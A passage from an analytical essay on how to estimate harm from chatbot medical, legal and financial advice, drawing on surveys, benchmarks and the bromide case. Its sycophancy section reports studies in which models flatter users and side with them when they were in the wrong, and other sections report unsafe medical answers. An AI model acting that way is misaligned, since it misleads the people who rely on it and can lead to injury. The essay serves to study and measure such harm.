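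The harm from a failed lawsuit also depends on what the plaintiff would have done without the AI's advice. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman to sue her former landlord, and she loses. If she would not otherwise have sued, her harm is the filing fee, the lost time and anything the court orders her to pay. If she would otherwise have hired a lawyer and won, her harm includes the compensation she would have received. Dismissal rates for AI-drafted complaints are therefore weak evidence of harm unless we know what the plaintiffs would have done otherwise.

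With investments, a bad comparator can make ordinary bad luck look like harm from the advice. Suppose a woman puts £10,000 into shares that a chatbot chose, and they fall by 22% in a year when the whole market falls by 20%. If she would otherwise have bought a fund that tracks the market, the advice cost her £200. If she would have left the money in a savings account, it cost her £2,200 plus interest. Had the market risen by 20% and her shares by 18%, the comparison with savings would show a gain of nearly £1,800, even though her shares had again trailed the market by £200. It is fairer to compare the choice of shares with the market, and to judge the decision to invest at all by its results over many good and bad years.

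A delay in seeking care is harder to judge. When a chatbot tells a woman that a breast lump can wait a month, the delay does no physical harm if the lump is benign, but she may die if it is a cancer that spreads in that time. Her doctors usually can't know what they would have found a month earlier. But researchers can compare how advanced cancers were at diagnosis in a large group of chatbot users and a similar group of non-users.

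Comparing each patient's health before and after the advice would not solve this problem. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than before, but she has clearly harmed him. Likewise, a patient whose condition stays the same for a month after the advice may have lost a month of recovery.

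Some of the harm falls on people who never used the chatbot. A hopeless lawsuit filed on a chatbot's advice takes up a judge's time and costs the other side money. Runciman and colleagues use a separate term, "organizational outcome", for effects on institutions, such as extra use of resources. It makes sense to count these effects separately, and to subtract any time courts save when chatbot advice leads people not to sue.

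Changing the comparator partway through an argument can even produce a contradiction. Stensrud returned to the subject with a different co-author. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in a paper also called *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways to handle a dormant tuberculosis infection, with outcomes ranked from 1, which is death, to 6, a cure without side effects:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 of patients die (rank 1); 5/6 stay infected (rank 4) |
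| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop highly drug-resistant infection (rank 2); 1/2 recover, with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant infection (rank 3); 1/6 recover, without side effects (rank 6) |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, because half of them reach rank 5, which beats both 1 and 4. Weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, because everyone who would have ended at rank 2 gets 3 or 6 instead. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment, because five-sixths would have been at rank 4 without treatment and only one-sixth can reach rank 6 with weak antibiotics. Someone who counted how many people were better or worse off in this way could similarly find that chatbots are better than search engines, search engines are better than using neither, and using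 neither is better than using chatbots. Comparing average outcomes avoids this circular ranking. If the steps between ranks are equal, the average is 3.5 for all three treatment options.

### Whether only net harm should guide policy

In the example with 10,000 users, banning the chatbot would save 40 people and hurt 60. The argument for looking only at net harm runs as follows:

1. A rule about chatbots affects everyone who would use them, including the people whom the advice would spare.
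2. Nobody can tell beforehand which users the advice will hurt and which it will spare.
3. A bad outcome matters equally whether AI advice caused it or could have prevented it.
4. Policy should leave people with as few bad outcomes as possible.
5. Regulators should therefore choose the rule with the lowest net harm and ignore gross harm.

Sarvet and Stensrud do not take a side overall, but they point out that if policymakers reject the third premise and give extra weight to deaths that a treatment causes, more people will generally die. A regulator who counted each person hurt by the chatbot twice would weigh 80 harms against the 60 people it helped and ban it, and there would be 160 bad outcomes instead of 140.

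One objection is that the 40 people harmed and the 60 helped are different people, and a man with a bleeding stomach gains nothing when strangers avoid strokes. Defenders of measuring net harm can reply that before anyone knows who will be unlucky, the chatbot lowers everyone's risk from 1.6% to 1.4%, so each user has reason to accept it. This reply works only if the chatbot does lower everyone's risk. In the example split by age, the risk for older people rises from 1.2% to 1.7%, and they have no reason to accept that for the benefit of the young. But a regulator who calculated net harm for each age group would see this. If only younger people used the chatbot, there would be 60 + 55 = 115 bad outcomes, fewer than under either a ban or unrestricted use.

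A more serious problem is that the argument treats the chatbot as fixed. Yan and colleagues separate the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through an intermediate step, which with a chatbot might be a decision not to see a doctor. In a case they construct, each route harms half of the people, but nobody is worse off overall because the other route makes up for the harm. If a company could stop its chatbot from discouraging urgent visits while keeping its useful explanations, the 40 people harmed might fall to 10, with the 60 still spared. To find such fixes, someone has to study the people who were hurt. So even someone who accepts the first four premises should not ignore gross harm.

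Other critics reject the third premise because they think a company owes a duty to each user and cannot excuse a careless injury by pointing to the people it helped. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) reports Seana Shiffrin's view that our reasons not to harm people seem stronger than our reasons to benefit them. He replies that a definition of harm need not settle how much each harm matters. A duty to each user also does not require the company to guarantee a good outcome. Sarvet and Stensrud note that a doctor can meet the standard of due care with a treatment that does as well on average as the alternative, even though some patients do worse on it. A company could therefore owe the man on warfarin compensation for a careless answer without having to withdraw a chatbot that helps more people than it hurts.

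Some philosophers object to defining harm by what would otherwise have happened. Johansson and Risberg give the example of the Joker spraying tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, when he would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would have been, but the Joker has surely harmed him. Similarly, a chatbot might recommend a useless diet to someone who would otherwise have found a dangerous one online. A measure of net harm would count this as an improvement, which is right for a regulator deciding whether to allow the chatbot, but the advice was still bad. Johansson and Risberg prefer to say that an event harms people if it adversely affects their well-being. This fits their example better, but they do not analyse what "adversely affect" means, so their account gives researchers little help with counting harms.

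Johansson and Risberg quote Ben Bradley's more radical view that the notion of harm should "go the way of phlogiston", a substance chemists once wrongly believed in. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases there is no fact about whether the victim would have been better off. If he is right, the number 40 may have no exact meaning, because nobody could list the people it covers, even in principle. Researchers could still compare the 140 bad outcomes in one group with the 160 in the other, so this objection is less of a problem for net harm than for gross harm.

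### What to measure, and how long it takes to appear

Useful outcomes are ones that somebody records anyway and that plainly matter to the person:

| Domain | Outcome | Typical time to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury from a medicine, emergency admission | Hours to months |
| Health | How advanced a cancer is at diagnosis, death from it | Months to years |
| Law | Missed deadline, fine, order to pay the other side's costs | Weeks to a few years |
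| Law | Money or a home won or lost, including by settlement | Months to years |
| Finance | Missed debt payment, tax penalty, loss to fraud | Days to a few years |
| Finance | Investment return after fees, compared with the market | Years to decades |

Hospital, court and financial records all have gaps. Hospitals record admissions but seldom what the patient read beforehand. Courts record judgments, but the terms of many settlements stay private, and a tenant who gives up a deposit because of bad advice may leave no record. Banks and brokers can see losses on the accounts they hold, but not what the customer would have done with the money without the advice.

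The delays also make some harms easier to detect than others. A study that followed people for a year would find most injuries from wrong doses. It would also find slower poisoning, such as that of a man who took bromide for about three months after consulting ChatGPT. But it would miss most of the damage from bad pension advice.

When harm takes years to appear, researchers can partly get around the delay by measuring the decision instead of the final outcome. If a chatbot steers someone with £10,000 into a fund that charges one percentage point more than an equivalent one, the difference after a year is only about £100. If the investments grow by 5% a year before the extra charge, the difference after 30 years is about £10,800, and a researcher can calculate it on the day the person buys the fund. A cancelled hospital appointment is also easy to record, but the harm from cancelling it depends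 on what the doctor would have found.

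## How a wrong answer becomes a changed decision

The chain from use to outcome gives a formula for expected gross harm:

gross harm = decisions × share with unsafe advice × share of those followed × share of those that end in injury

As an invented example, suppose people make a million decisions using AI advice. The advice is unsafe in 5% of them (50,000), people follow the unsafe advice in 40% of those cases (20,000), and it causes an injury in 2% of the cases where they follow it (400). The error rate is 5%, but the harm rate is 0.04%, which is 125 times lower.

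Each share applies only to the cases left after the previous step. The 40% is the share of unsafe advice that people follow, which may differ from the share of all advice they follow. The 2% leaves out people who would have been injured anyway. Researchers have tested many answers for safety and have some evidence on how often people act on advice. They know least about the last share, because measuring it requires finding people who acted on unsafe advice and checking what happened to them. If that share were 0.1% instead of 2%, there would be 20 injuries, and at 10% there would be 2,000.

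### What tests of answers measure

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, asked four chatbots 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Physicians reviewed the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one, and marked an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.5% for GPT-4o. The researchers collected nearly all the answers in late 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

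An answer can be unsafe in this sense without endangering most of the people who read it. When asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested drinks including water, soup and herbal tea. The physician objected that these can kill an infant. Omitting that warning is serious, but a parent with a six-year-old could follow the advice safely. If 5% of the children concerned were infants, the answer would endanger only that 5%. The chatbots rarely asked about the patient before answering, so they usually had no way to tell whether the child was an infant.

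Draelos and colleagues multiply the lowest error rate by 43 million questions a month and get more than 2 million unsafe answers a month. This covers only the first two steps of the formula. The 43 million is an estimate of how many people ask at least once a month, so the real number of questions is probably higher. Only one physician judged each answer, and no physicians answered the same questions for comparison. The researchers believe doctors would give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but acknowledge that the true rate is unknown.

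A more elaborate test, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), covers the advice that doctors seek from specialists. Its 100 cases are built from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Each case lists about 40 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A 1 means that doing it could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that failing to do it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed. An AI grader compares each model's plan with the list.

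The 2026 version of the benchmark covers 20 recent general models and four specialised clinical tools. The share of cases with potentially severe errors ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. The clinical tools, which look up medical articles or guidelines before answering, did best. One case involved a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted badly to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of a weaker answer.

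Doximity's *Which AI gives the safest medical advice* mentions test results for two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, although the company was advertising that its own product had beaten them. Scores seem to be improving, but they are difficult to compare with those from the first version of the test. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reported that the best general model in that version made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases. The newer figure counts cases with at least one error rather than total errors, and the researchers also changed their main measures.

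The "potential for harm" in these results is the harm that could result if a doctor did only what was written in the model's plan. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. A competent doctor would notice many of these gaps, and the grader sometimes counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading the scores as rates of harm in real care. A member of the public is less able to fill such gaps, so the same omission could be more dangerous at home than in a clinic.

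They also scored a plan of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better. This comparison is useful for patients who would otherwise get no advice, but many chatbot users would have tried a search engine or a doctor.

Even a perfect score would not guarantee good advice to the public, because lay people describe their problems differently from doctors. When Wu and colleagues changed details that should have made no difference to the right plan, every model did worse. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 models the same 19 mental health cases in the words of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient. Many models answered the clinician like a consulting colleague but gave the caregiver and the patient simpler, more hedged advice. When asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, the models more often suggested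 options they had rated worse than neutral for the same case. They usually attached conditions to these suggestions, but someone who asks which pills to take may get a worse suggestion than someone who asks what to do. The study gives no error rate because experts disagree about many of these treatments, so it did not mark answers right or wrong.

The direction of an error matters as much as its frequency. A needless trip to a clinic takes time and money, but it is much less likely to kill someone than a heart attack treated as indigestion. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 symptom descriptions, asking each time whether the person needed emergency care, ordinary care or only self-care. The best model was right 78% of the time. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when the researchers asked several times and took the least urgent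 answer, which suggests that the models tended to be too cautious.

### Correct answers that do not help

People can also make a bad decision with a chatbot that knows the right answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran the Oxford experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain acted out medical scenarios. Doctors helped to write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use any source they liked. Participants had to identify the condition and choose what to do about it. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

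| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. The gap between the models alone and their users was about 60 percentage points for identifying the condition but only 12 for choosing what to do, because the models were not very good at choosing what to do. That choice matters more for injuries, because someone who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets to hospital.

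Information can get lost when a person leaves out a symptom or fails to pick the right condition from a long reply. Bean and colleagues attribute the failures to the interaction between users and chatbots, and they found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted them. To apply the formula, researchers therefore have to judge the advice in conversations with real users. Testing only the models would give a miss rate of about 5%, but the people using them missed the condition more than 65% of the time.

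However, this is weak evidence of net harm. The published finding is that chatbot users did no better than the control group. If the two groups did about equally well, the chatbots neither helped nor hurt on average. The research group goes further on its website, where it says people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment".

One objection to the experiment is that its models are old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models, and the closest evidence comes from doctors. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians in the United States six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some without any AI. The physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4, a benefit that Bean and colleagues did not find for the public with older models. But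 the physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did. Doctors know much more than the public about what to ask and what to keep, so a lay person might use less of a newer model's good advice.

The other objection, from Reiter, is that people pretending to be patients care less than real patients. But the control group was pretending too, so a general lack of effort could explain why everyone did badly but does not so easily explain why the chatbots failed to help. It could explain both if a good conversation with a chatbot takes more effort than a web search, in which case real patients would get more out of chatbots than the experiment suggests.

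### How often people follow advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has produced the best evidence on reliance. In its study *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

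The 75.6% figure comes from participants who were mostly following sound advice, because the researchers ran every reply through a filter that replaced anything it flagged as harmful. It should not be used in the formula as the share of unsafe advice that people follow, since that share will be lower if people can spot bad advice. With the other invented inputs unchanged, the formula gives 750 injuries if people follow 75% of unsafe advice and 100 if they follow 10%.

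The answers were also self-reported, so some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Others may have done what they were going to do anyway. For example, someone who already planned to go to bed earlier could truthfully say they had followed a chatbot's advice to do so. The high figure for hobbies, where little was at stake, makes both explanations more plausible.

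People did not seem to be more careful when the stakes were higher. Luettgau and colleagues used an AI grader to judge how consequential, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming each piece of advice was. Participants reported following more than 60% of the advice in the highest-stakes groups, and the researchers found no clear relationship between stakes and following. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% had followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. If people tended to ignore the most dangerous advice, there would be fewer injuries than the average rates imply. Suppose half of the 50,000 unsafe answers are harmless in practice and the other half injure 4% of those who follow them. If people follow 70% of the harmless answers and 10% of the dangerous ones, they follow 40% overall, but there are 25,000 × 10% × 4% = 100 injuries, compared with the 50,000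 × 40% × 2% = 400 that the averages imply. The British results give little reason to expect such good judgement, although most participants brought fairly minor problems.

The experiment also produced a much lower rate of unsafe advice than the physicians had found for the same model. After reviewing the replies that the filter had flagged, the researchers estimated that 22 people, or 0.96%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply without it. Draelos and colleagues had rated 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions and the definition of harm. People talking about their jobs and friendships give a chatbot fewer chances to make a dangerous mistake than people asking how to treat a baby, and the physicians counted anything that could harm some patient. The lower figure also leaves out any harmful replies that the filter missed.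 In the invented example, using 0.96% gives 77 injuries and using 13.5% gives 1,080, so even a fairly well-studied input can change the estimate by a factor of 14.

Giving GPT-4o information about the participant, such as their age and answers to a questionnaire, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Commercial chatbots can remember far more about a regular user, so the effect may be larger outside the experiment. People were also more likely to follow advice they found surprising. Surprising advice may teach people something new, but it can also be wrong.

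### Whether people notice wrong answers

Lay people may find it hard to tell good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a 2026 study of medical reasoning in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential for harm, but the lay people liked all three models about equally. The raters were few, and most were young and well educated, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that users' satisfaction is a poor substitute for an expert's check. Lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand.

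Even experts sometimes accept wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians who treat skin problems each answered 16 questions with a model's help. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they should not have. If a model is usually right, checking every answer seems like a waste of time, so people may stop looking for the few that are wrong.

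A warning may not solve this problem. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to read either a standard disclaimer or a more detailed account of chatbot risks. The detailed account reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and reduced it more when it dealt specifically with health. But it did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew little about AI started with more trust and more confidence in their own judgement, and their trust fell the most.

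Neither result shows whether the participants would have followed bad advice less often, because trusting advice is different from acting on it. A warning that makes people equally suspicious of every answer could reduce gross harm but also prevent some of the good that chatbots do. The best warning for reducing net harm helps people reject wrong answers and keep right ones. Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people were that they could tell the two apart, but not how well they did it.

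### Legal and financial advice

These experiments mostly concern health and personal life, and their figures may not apply to lawsuits and investments. The closest comparison is the career conversations in the British experiment, where people followed advice somewhat less often than they did for health, at 64.8% compared with 73.0%. Most chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey also had another source of help, which might have exposed a mistake. But a second source can expose a mistake only if it covers the same point. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a deadline and a friend about the strength of the case has not checked the deadline.

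For financial advice, it also makes sense to change the last step of the formula by replacing the share injured with the average loss. A patient who follows unsafe medical advice often comes to no harm, whereas someone who buys an overpriced fund is almost certain to lose a little. Suppose people ask about a million investments of £10,000 each, 5% of the answers recommend a fund that charges one percentage point too much, and people follow 40% of those recommendations. The 20,000 buyers would lose about £2 million in total in the first year, but each would lose only about £100 and so would be unlikely to complain.

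In law, the same wrong answer can do serious harm or none. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for a claim, the tenant may lose the whole claim, however strong it was. Missing the deadline for a hopeless claim may even save the tenant money. The average loss therefore depends heavily on how many of the claims people bring to chatbots are good, which a test of the chatbot's legal knowledge would not measure.

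### Sycophancy

The formula is easiest to use if the quality of the advice and people's willingness to follow it are unrelated. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much, links the two. When a user is wrong, a sycophantic chatbot is likely to be wrong too, and people may be especially willing to act on an answer that supports their beliefs.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what their users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than human respondents. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

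They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to take steps such as apologising. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. People trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again. Telling people that the reply came from an AI instead of a person did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

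These experiments compared sycophantic replies with more critical ones rather than with no reply, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Participants reported what they were willing to do, but the researchers did not check whether they later apologised. In the British experiment, Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between a conversation's overall sycophancy and whether people followed the advice. When they analysed the components of sycophancy separately, people followed the advice more often in conversations with more flattery or validation. However, they had not planned that analysis in advance, and people who already want to act may invite more encouragement.

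It is unclear whether sycophancy would have similar effects on medical, legal and financial decisions, but people who turn to AI because a provider dismissed them, as some in the Gallup poll did, seem particularly exposed to it. Some of them will have been right, and may have benefited a lot from a chatbot that addressed their concerns. But a chatbot that agreed with all of them would also encourage those who were wrong.

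The harm from such agreement depends on what would have happened without it. Without a chatbot's approval, a man who has decided to stop taking his blood pressure pills might stop anyway, or his sister might talk him out of it.

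## When a bad outcome can be attributed to AI advice

Attribution is the judgement that AI advice caused a particular outcome. Suppose the man who stopped taking his blood pressure pills with a chatbot's approval has a stroke six months later. Attributing the stroke to the chatbot's advice requires believing both that he would have kept taking the pills if the chatbot had objected and that the pills would have prevented the stroke. The man knows best whether an objection would have changed his mind, and his doctor knows best what the pills would have done.

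### Patients' own judgements

One widely repeated figure on harm from AI health advice depends entirely on what patients believe. In November 2025 the polling firm Abacus Data surveyed about 5,000 Canadians online for the Canadian Medical Association (CMA), which represents doctors. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) carries the CMA's press release, which describes people who follow AI advice as "five times more likely to experience harms" than other Canadians.

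Global News' *Using AI for medical advice can cause you harm, Canadian doctors warn* words the finding more carefully, saying that people who followed AI advice were five times more likely to report an adverse reaction or a negative effect on their health as a result. In CP24's *Experts divided as more people turning to AI for health advice* (2026), however, the CMA's president, Margot Burnell, presented the figure as a fivefold increase in the risk of adverse effects. By April, in CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026), she was applying it to advice from online sources in general.

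The press release omits the question's wording and the percentages behind the ratio, which could be 5% and 1% or 50% and 10%. An earlier survey in the same series allows a rough guess. In November 2024, 23% of 3,727 Canadians said they had had an adverse reaction or negative health impact from following online health advice, whether or not it came from AI (The Laker, 2025). The guess assumes that this share was the same a year later, and that the followers of AI advice were the roughly 38% who said they had used ChatGPT for treatment advice. A fivefold ratio would then mean that about 46% of followers and 9% of everyone else reported harm. If nearly half of followers did report harm, much of it was presumably minor, such as an upset stomach.

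The ratio could also be large even if AI advice were no worse than other online advice. If the 2025 survey asked the same question as the 2024 survey, many people in the comparison group (those who didn't follow AI advice) had followed no online advice at all, so they had no harm from it to report. Suppose 30% of people who follow online advice report harm from it, whether it comes from a chatbot or a website. If one in five people in the comparison group follow advice from a website, 6% of the group will report harm, and the ratio will be 30 ÷ 6 = 5. A fairer survey would compare people who followed AI advice with people who followed advice from websites.

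Confounding by illness could have a similar effect, because sick people have more reason to look for treatment advice and more chance of getting worse. In this invented example, AI advice has no effect on anyone. Half of those who follow it are ill, compared with 5% of other people, and bad outcomes strike 20% of the ill and 1% of the well:

| Group | Ill | Well | Total bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
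| 2,000 followers of AI advice | 1,000 people, 200 bad outcomes | 1,000 people, 10 bad outcomes | 210 |
| 2,000 other people | 100 people, 20 bad outcomes | 1,900 people, 19 bad outcomes | 39 |

The ratio is 210 ÷ 39, or about 5.4. The Canadian respondents also had to blame the advice for what happened to them, but the ratio would stay the same if both groups blamed advice for the same share of their bad outcomes.

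However, illness alone could produce a fivefold ratio only in an extreme case, where it was at least five times as common among people who followed AI advice as among other people. If 30% of followers and 15% of others were ill, the ratio would be only about 1.7. Rock Health found that chatbot users and non-users rated their own health about the same, although people who follow treatment advice may be sicker than people who only ask questions. Illness probably explains some of the Canadian result, but the choice of comparison group could easily matter more.

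Among people who acted on AI health information in a survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 43% of those taking GLP-1 drugs, a class of medicines for diabetes and weight loss, reported negative outcomes, compared with 23% of those not taking them. Among the GLP-1 users, the figure was 63% for those who got their prescriptions through informal sources and 38% for those who got them from a healthcare professional. Chatbots may give worse advice about these drugs, but the drugs also have side effects, so a nauseous patient could blame either the advice or the drug.

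Patients can't easily tell whether AI advice caused an outcome because they don't see what would have happened without it. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a rash may credit the chatbot if the rash clears up or blame it if the rash spreads, even if the advice made no difference. Patients can also miss harm that the advice did cause, such as the effect of a month's delay on a cancer.

Taking the Canadian figure at face value means also accepting what patients say about the benefits. In a March 2026 King's College London survey of 2,093 UK adults, 59% of those who had used AI for health advice said it had been good for their physical health, and 53% said it had been good for their mental health (King's Health Partners, 2026). The Mental Health Commission of Canada's *Millions of People in Canada Are Finding AI-Enabled Support for Mental Health* (2026) reports that about six million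 Canadians had used AI tools for mental health support in the past year and that most found them effective, though they may have been getting better anyway.

The Canadian survey also used an opt-in sample, so its margin of error is unknown. The press release gives 1.38 percentage points, which is the margin for a random sample of the same size. Opt-in sampling is a more serious problem for the absolute percentages than for the ratio, since it would take an unusual sample to create a fivefold difference between two groups within it.

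### Doctors' judgements

The Canadian Medical Association also polled 645 practising physicians in April 2026, and 97% said they had had to intervene after a patient followed false or misleading health information from the internet. Of those polled, 34% said they had to do so often, 45% sometimes and 18% rarely (*Doctors report false health information*, 2026).

The 97% covers all online information, including AI, so it can't be used to work out how many of the doctors had seen a patient follow bad advice from a chatbot. It also includes both doctors who dealt with harm and doctors who prevented it. Burnell gave CP24 the example of a patient who made a rash worse by using a steroid cream that an online source had recommended. A doctor who talked a patient out of buying the cream would count equally.

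The figure is also a share of doctors, so it can be high even if the problem affects very few patients. Suppose each doctor has 2,000 appointments a year, and in one of every 2,000, the patient has followed bad online advice. After three and a half years, doctors will have seen an average of 3.5 such patients each, and about 97% of doctors will have seen at least one. A third of doctors answered "often," which suggests the problem is more common than this, but "often" could mean every day or every month.

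Doctors are better placed than patients to judge whether a cream made a rash worse, because they have seen many rashes. But they don't see the people who followed a chatbot's advice and recovered at home, and they usually have to take the patient's word for what the chatbot wrote. The poll had no question about how often online information had helped. Maurice St. Martin, a family doctor in Sudbury, Ontario, told CP24 that patients who come to him after consulting AI "may be on the right track".

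### How drug safety judges a single case

Specialists in pharmacovigilance have to make the same kind of judgement about medicines. A patient takes a new pill and gets a rash, which might have appeared anyway. The specialists look at four things in particular:

- Timing: whether the rash appeared after the patient took the pill, and within a plausible period.
- Stopping: whether it cleared up when the patient stopped taking the pill, which they call dechallenge.
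- Restarting: whether it returned when the patient took the pill again, which they call rechallenge.
- Other causes: whether an illness, another medicine or something else could explain it.

Restarting the pill is especially informative because a rash that comes and goes with it is unlikely to be a coincidence. But restarting can also be dangerous, so doctors seldom do it on purpose after a serious reaction.

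The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, turns these considerations into ten questions with points for each answer. The drug counts as a definite cause at 9 points or more, a probable one at 5 to 8, a possible one at 1 to 4, and a doubtful one at 0 or less. The WHO-UMC system uses categories without points. It comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which runs the WHO's international drug monitoring work. A link is "certain" if the timing fits, the patient improved after stopping the drug, nothing else plausibly explains the reaction and, where a restart is necessary as a test, the reaction came back. A "probable" link doesn't need the restart. A link is "possible" if another illness or drug could also explain the reaction, and "unlikely" if the timing makes a connection improbable and there is a plausible alternative. It is "conditional" when assessors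 need more data, and "unassessable" when they cannot get it.

Even for drugs, these methods seldom establish from a report alone whether the drug caused the harm. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, applied the Naranjo scale to 723 reports from the FDA's database of suspected side effects. The assessors gave no points for timing in 99% of cases because the reports didn't include treatment dates. They gave no points in any case for drug levels in the blood, changes in dose or similar past reactions, because that information was also missing. The average score was 2.5, in the "possible" range. GPT-5.2 scored the same reports and often awarded points for timing anyway, by inferring the order of events from context.

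### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The case of the man who took bromide after consulting ChatGPT is much better documented than most of those drug reports. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he said he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

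His blood test showed far too much chloride, but the reading was false because bromide interferes with the usual test. The doctors consulted poison control specialists and concluded that bromide poisoning, or bromism, was the most likely explanation. A test for bromide eventually found 1,700 milligrams per litre of blood, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

Once he had improved, the man explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

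Attributing his illness to ChatGPT requires two judgements, one about whether bromide made him ill and another about whether ChatGPT's answer led him to take it. The Naranjo scale was designed for the judgement about bromide. Its point values have no established meaning for advice, but going through the questions shows where the evidence is missing:

| Naranjo question | Points for yes / no | Did bromide cause the psychosis? | Did ChatGPT's answer cause him to take bromide? |
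|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | None cited: 0 |
| Did it happen after the exposure? | +2 / −1 | Yes: +2 | Yes, by his account: +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | Does not apply: 0 |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 / −1 | Not tried: 0 | Does not apply: 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 / +2 | Perhaps: −1 | Yes: −1 |
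| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Not tried: 0 | Does not apply: 0 |
| Was there a toxic amount in the blood? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | No transcript: 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Unknown: 0 | No transcript: 0 |
| Had he reacted similarly before? | +1 / 0 | No sign of it: 0 | Unknown: 0 |
| Is there objective evidence? | +1 / 0 | Blood tests: +1 | None: 0 |
| Total | | 5 (probable) | 1 (possible) |

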